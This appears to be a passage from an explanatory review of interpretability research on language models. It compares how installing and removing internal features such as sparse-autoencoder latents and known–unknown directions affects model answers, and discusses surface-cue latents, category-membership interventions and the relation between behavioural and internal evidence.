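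Such a gap can arise when a "yes" requires two internal features at once. If the model outputs "yes" only when one feature represents an absorbent head and another represents a firm attachment to the stick, removing either feature loses the "yes", but installing only one has little effect. If either feature is enough, installing one has a large effect and removing one has a small effect. A small removal fraction alone therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses an internal feature.

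Rates close to 0% or 100% can also distort the fractions, so the calculation is worth repeating with log odds. In this example, the installation fraction becomes 0.25 and the removal fraction 0.79, so the gap isn't a ceiling effect.

### What Che and Li found

The main case concerns two sparse-autoencoder latents that Javier Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The first is more active when the prompt names a film, song, city or basketball player that the model can recall facts about, and the second is more active when the model can't. Steering with the second, the "unknown entity" latent, makes the model decline to answer questions such as who directed a film.

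Che and Li confirmed both the association and the control. On 400 questions about unknown entities, strong steering raised the abstention rate from 33% to 79%. When they set the latent to 15.5, a high but natural value, on 400 new questions, the rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2).

The 46-point and 1.5-point effects are not directly comparable, because the strong steering changed the hidden states from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, while the second experiment changed only the hidden state at the last token of the name. For a fairer comparison, Che and Li's third condition also changed only that token, but set the latent to 117.8. This is about the value that the strong steering produces there, and the highest value on the unedited questions was 31.7. Abstentions rose by 12 points. Pushing the latent beyond its natural range therefore made a clear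 difference, but much of the 46-point effect probably came from changing more tokens.

A second test compared common and rare names for the same thing. Over 500 pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used the common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used the rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the value of the "known entity" latent lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so this latent did not capture the information in the hidden state that improved the answers.

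Che and Li also tested *known–unknown directions*, each calculated as the average hidden state for unknown entities minus the average for known ones. As a case likely to succeed, they used 147 latents that Samuel Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The behaviour they tested in this case was the model's preference for a singular verb over a plural one.

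| Internal feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| "Unknown entity" latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| "Known entity" latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

The agreement latents almost fully explain the verb preference. Che and Li derived the two known–unknown directions in the same way, but the directions show opposite patterns. The Llama direction is almost enough to make the model abstain, but removing it changes little, as one would expect if other parts of the model carry the same information. Removing the Gemma direction does change the model's behaviour, but the direction has little effect on its own.

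The low figures for the two latents are uncertain. They come from 148 pairs of questions, and the 95% interval for installing the "unknown entity" latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the latent could account for up to about a third of the contrast. The comparison with agreement is also uneven, because it sets one latent at one layer against 147 latents across six layers. Neither declining to answer nor choosing a verb form requires the model to decide what kind of thing an object is, so an internal feature for "mop" could score quite differently.

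The fractions also depend on how the experimenter sets a latent's value. For the agreement latents, Che and Li first added each latent's pattern to the hidden state in proportion to the requested change. Re-encoding the altered state with the autoencoder didn't give exactly the requested values, so they tried a second method that adjusted the state until it did. This matched the requested values far more closely, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56, while removal was 0.98. Later layers take the hidden state as input, not the autoencoder's description of it, so matching the requested values more closely doesn't guarantee a more natural state.

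### Latents that respond to surface wording

Before testing whether a model uses a latent, researchers need to know what the latent responds to. They often look for latents that are much more active on one kind of text than another, then name them after the difference. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text, taking the top 100 from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

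They first inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated 45% to 90% of the latents, including those with only weak effects. In the 14 combinations with full figures in the main text, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect.

Gemini 3 Pro then looked for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining latents. It wrote text without reasoning that might activate a latent, and reworded reasoning that might not. None of the 248 passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test was demanding, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a test that no latent could pass would also give 0 out of 248. Running it on latents already known to track a concept would show how strict it is.

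Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse autoencoders may favour such cues. A standard sparse autoencoder balances accurate reconstruction against a penalty on the total activity of its latents:

(error in reconstructing the hidden state)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the activations)

In their simplified case, where each latent has its own direction at right angles to the others, the best solution shrinks every component of the hidden state by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. As an invented example, suppose a cue word contributes 1 along a single direction, while the reasoning varies by about 0.1 along each of 100 other directions, giving both the same total strength. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps 0.8 of its size, but about 95% of the reasoning components become zero. An autoencoder can therefore preserve the cue while losing most of the variation between pieces of reasoning.

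A latent found by comparing descriptions of mops with descriptions of hammers might respond only to the words "bucket" and "spill". One could test this by adding "spill" to a story about a hammer and by describing a mop without either word.

Ma and colleagues also steered the model with three of the reasoning latents, adding twice each latent's highest observed activation. Accuracy on a science test fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one latent and to 33.3% with another. Because the added values were so far outside the natural range, these drops are weak evidence about whether the model reasons with these latents.

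### Concepts behind text classification

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) come closer to studying category judgements in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. They adapted seven language models to sort texts, for example by news topic or by whether a post is offensive. On each model's hidden states, they then trained a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that had to reproduce the model's label from a few of the latents. This training makes those latents more likely to encode whatever distinguishes the labels. In one news classifier, they found concepts narrower than the news categories, including one for technology companies and another for cybersecurity and spam.

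Replacing the hidden state with its reconstruction from at most 20 of these concepts left the label unchanged for 96% to 98% of texts, averaged over four datasets. Setting one concept to zero changed the label in 10% to 18% of the texts where that concept was active. A rival method trained specifically to find influential concepts changed the label in 34% of such texts in one model. However, the texts that activated each of its concepts were less similar in meaning, so the most influential concepts were not the easiest for people to understand.

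Zero is a natural value to set these concepts to, since each is active in only about a tenth of texts. But a changed label is not a removal fraction in Che and Li's sense, because there was no matched text whose label the edit should have reproduced. The method also selects concepts by how well they predict the label, so a concept called "technology companies" could partly be the model's decision itself. This is more likely because Le Bail and colleagues took the hidden states from just before the end of the network. An experimenter could test whether the concept has a separate role by comparing matched texts that differ only in whether they mention a technology company.

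### Changing category membership inside a model

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) ran the closest intervention on categories, in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They asked four open models whether one category has a made-up property given that another does, as in "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" A model that relies on category membership should say yes for robins and no for bees, but one that relies on similarity may say yes for bees, since bees are more similar to birds than penguins are on the dimensions that Zheng and colleagues fitted to people's triplet choices.

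The researchers trained a method to find the part of the model's hidden state that stands for "B is a kind of A". They then replaced that part with its value from another question. The model's answer should become yes if that other question was about a member of the category, and no if it was about a non-member.

With a balanced mix of questions, the edited models gave the predicted answer in 80% to 90% of cases. When similarity and membership conflicted, the rate fell to between 63% and 85%, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra conclude that the models' representations mix the two. Some of the drop may have a simpler cause, because similarity also misled the unedited models, and the score counts an answer as correct only if it follows membership. The method did worse when they replaced yes and no with the unrelated words "chart" and "view", so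 it had not just learned an arbitrary link to two output words. All the questions were forced choices about inherited properties, not about what the model would call the animal.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, edited category features directly. They trained a sparse autoencoder to reserve one latent for each animal and one for each broader category, such as mammal. Suppressing a concept reduced accuracy on questions about it to between 0% and 2%, while accuracy on other concepts stayed between 91% and 100%. But they had first trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, on these facts and categories, and had used labels to assign each latent its meaning. The results therefore show that researchers can build latents that control such answers, but not that a language model normally uses anything similar.

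In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four open models a few examples of a relation and asked them to continue, either freely or by choosing from a list of options. One of the seven relations links a thing to its category, as in "apple" and "fruit". They ranked the models' *attention heads*, the separate units that make up each layer's attention mechanism, in two ways.

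The first ranking ordered attention heads by how much each affected the answer. To measure this, the experimenters scrambled the examples in a prompt, replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and recorded how much more probable the right answer became. The second ranking ordered heads by how similar each head's outputs were for the same relation across different formats. No head was in the top five of both rankings in any model.

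The heads that most affected the answers were also sensitive to format. For the same relation, their combined outputs in free and multiple-choice prompts pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Opiełka and colleagues took this output from multiple-choice questions about opposites and added it to a free prompt containing "salty". The probability of an opening bracket rose by 53 percentage points, because the multiple-choice format used brackets. Adding the output of heads that were more consistent across formats instead raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. An internal feature that controls whether a model picks "mop" from a list could similarly affect the format of a free answer without changing the name. However, the researchers selected the heads using all seven relations together, so their results don't show which heads matter for categories.

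Few intervention experiments have studied category membership, and apparently none has changed an internal feature of an object and measured both whether the model accepts a category name and whether it produces the name itself. Such an experiment would be fairly simple with an open model. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so if the description of the object comes first, its hidden states are the same whether the prompt goes on to ask "Is this a mop?" or "What would you call this object?" The experimenter can make the same edit at the end of the description in both cases, then compare the installation and removal fractions for the two questions.

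Made-up categories would help separate category membership from familiar word associations. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes training text that gives invented creatures invented properties, as in "bisder gruffles deakly", but never names the categories. The experimenter decides which creatures belong together and so knows the intended structure in advance.

### When behaviour and internal evidence conflict

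Suppose a model's answers suggest that its use of the word "mop" depends on absorbency, but removing an internal feature for absorbency hardly changes those answers. This result has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The behavioural inference was wrong. The model responded to the word "waxed", for example. | Test new objects that separate the word from absorbency. |
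| The experimenter chose the wrong internal feature. | Copy the whole hidden state from the matching object at the same token and layer. |
| The information is redundant, so other parts of the model supply it too. | Remove it at every token and layer, and try installing it. |
| Later layers compensate for the removal. | See whether their contribution to the answer grows after the edit. |

Copying the whole hidden state is a good first step. If this changes the answer but copying only the internal feature doesn't, as with the common and rare names, the experimenter probably has the right token and layer but the wrong feature. If neither changes the answer, the model may handle the information at another token or layer. Even if copying the whole state changes the answer, this doesn't show that absorbency was responsible, because the state also carries everything else that differs between the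 two descriptions.

An important internal feature can look irrelevant if the model carries the same information at other tokens or layers. Che and Li tested a direction for refusing instructions in Gemma. Setting it to its natural value for refusals, at one token in one layer, raised refusals by 29 percentage points. Setting it to its value for ordinary answers there lowered refusals by only 6 points, while removing the direction at every token and layer lowered them by 45. An experimenter who had tried only the second edit could have concluded that the direction hardly mattered. Removing the direction everywhere is a much less natural edit, so it should come with a control that removes random directions in the same way.

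Compensation differs from redundancy because it happens in response to the edit. Studies that Che and Li cite found that later parts of a network can make up for the loss of an attention layer or head. If a later layer contributes more to the "yes" only after the feature is removed, the small change in the answer understates the feature's normal effect.

The opposite conflict can also occur, where steering on absorbency has a strong effect but the model's ordinary answers give no sign that it relies on absorbency. The edit may have activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, or raised the score of the word "yes" whatever the question. Repeating the edit with a value that occurs naturally would test the first possibility, and repeating it with questions to which "no" would mean that the object is a mop would test the second.

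### Behaviour as the standard

One reason to judge internal findings by behaviour is that behaviour is what researchers are trying to explain. Friedman and Duede, who want to study how models behave across contexts first, borrow an example from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Someone who studied a single ostrich feather would not discover flight. They would have to see birds flap their wings before they could ask what feathers contribute.

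The other example concerns fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had applied signals across the whole fish and worked out how it avoids interference from other fish. They did not realise that prey produces narrower signals until they observed how the fish catch prey. Applying those signals revealed a filtering mechanism they had missed. A study of hidden states that used only ordinary mops and hammers could similarly miss whatever separates plain cloth from waxed cloth.

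The categories researchers look for also affect what they find inside a model. Friedman and Duede point to a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square was black or white gave very different results from probes for whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. Probes for "made of cloth" and "soaks up water" could give equally different results when a model processes text about mops.

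Che and Li's tests also depend on good behavioural evidence, because the natural contrast is a difference in behaviour. If every description of an intact object contains the word "cloth" and no description of an altered object does, an internal feature for that word could score close to 1 on both installation and removal, and the experimenter might mislabel it "absorbency". The internal tests would not reveal this mistake, but a description of blotting paper could, because blotting paper is absorbent but is not cloth.

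Behavioural evidence can mislead too. A model may encode information that its answers don't reveal, and two models that agree on every item in a test may still work differently inside. Internal evidence can help in these cases by suggesting what to test next. If a latent that affects the answer responds to "bucket", the experimenter can describe a hammer next to a bucket and ask the model whether the hammer is a mop. If the answer changes, the earlier behavioural conclusion was wrong. If nothing changes in any such test, the latent probably has little to do with how the model normally applies the word "mop", even if manipulating it strongly changes the answer.
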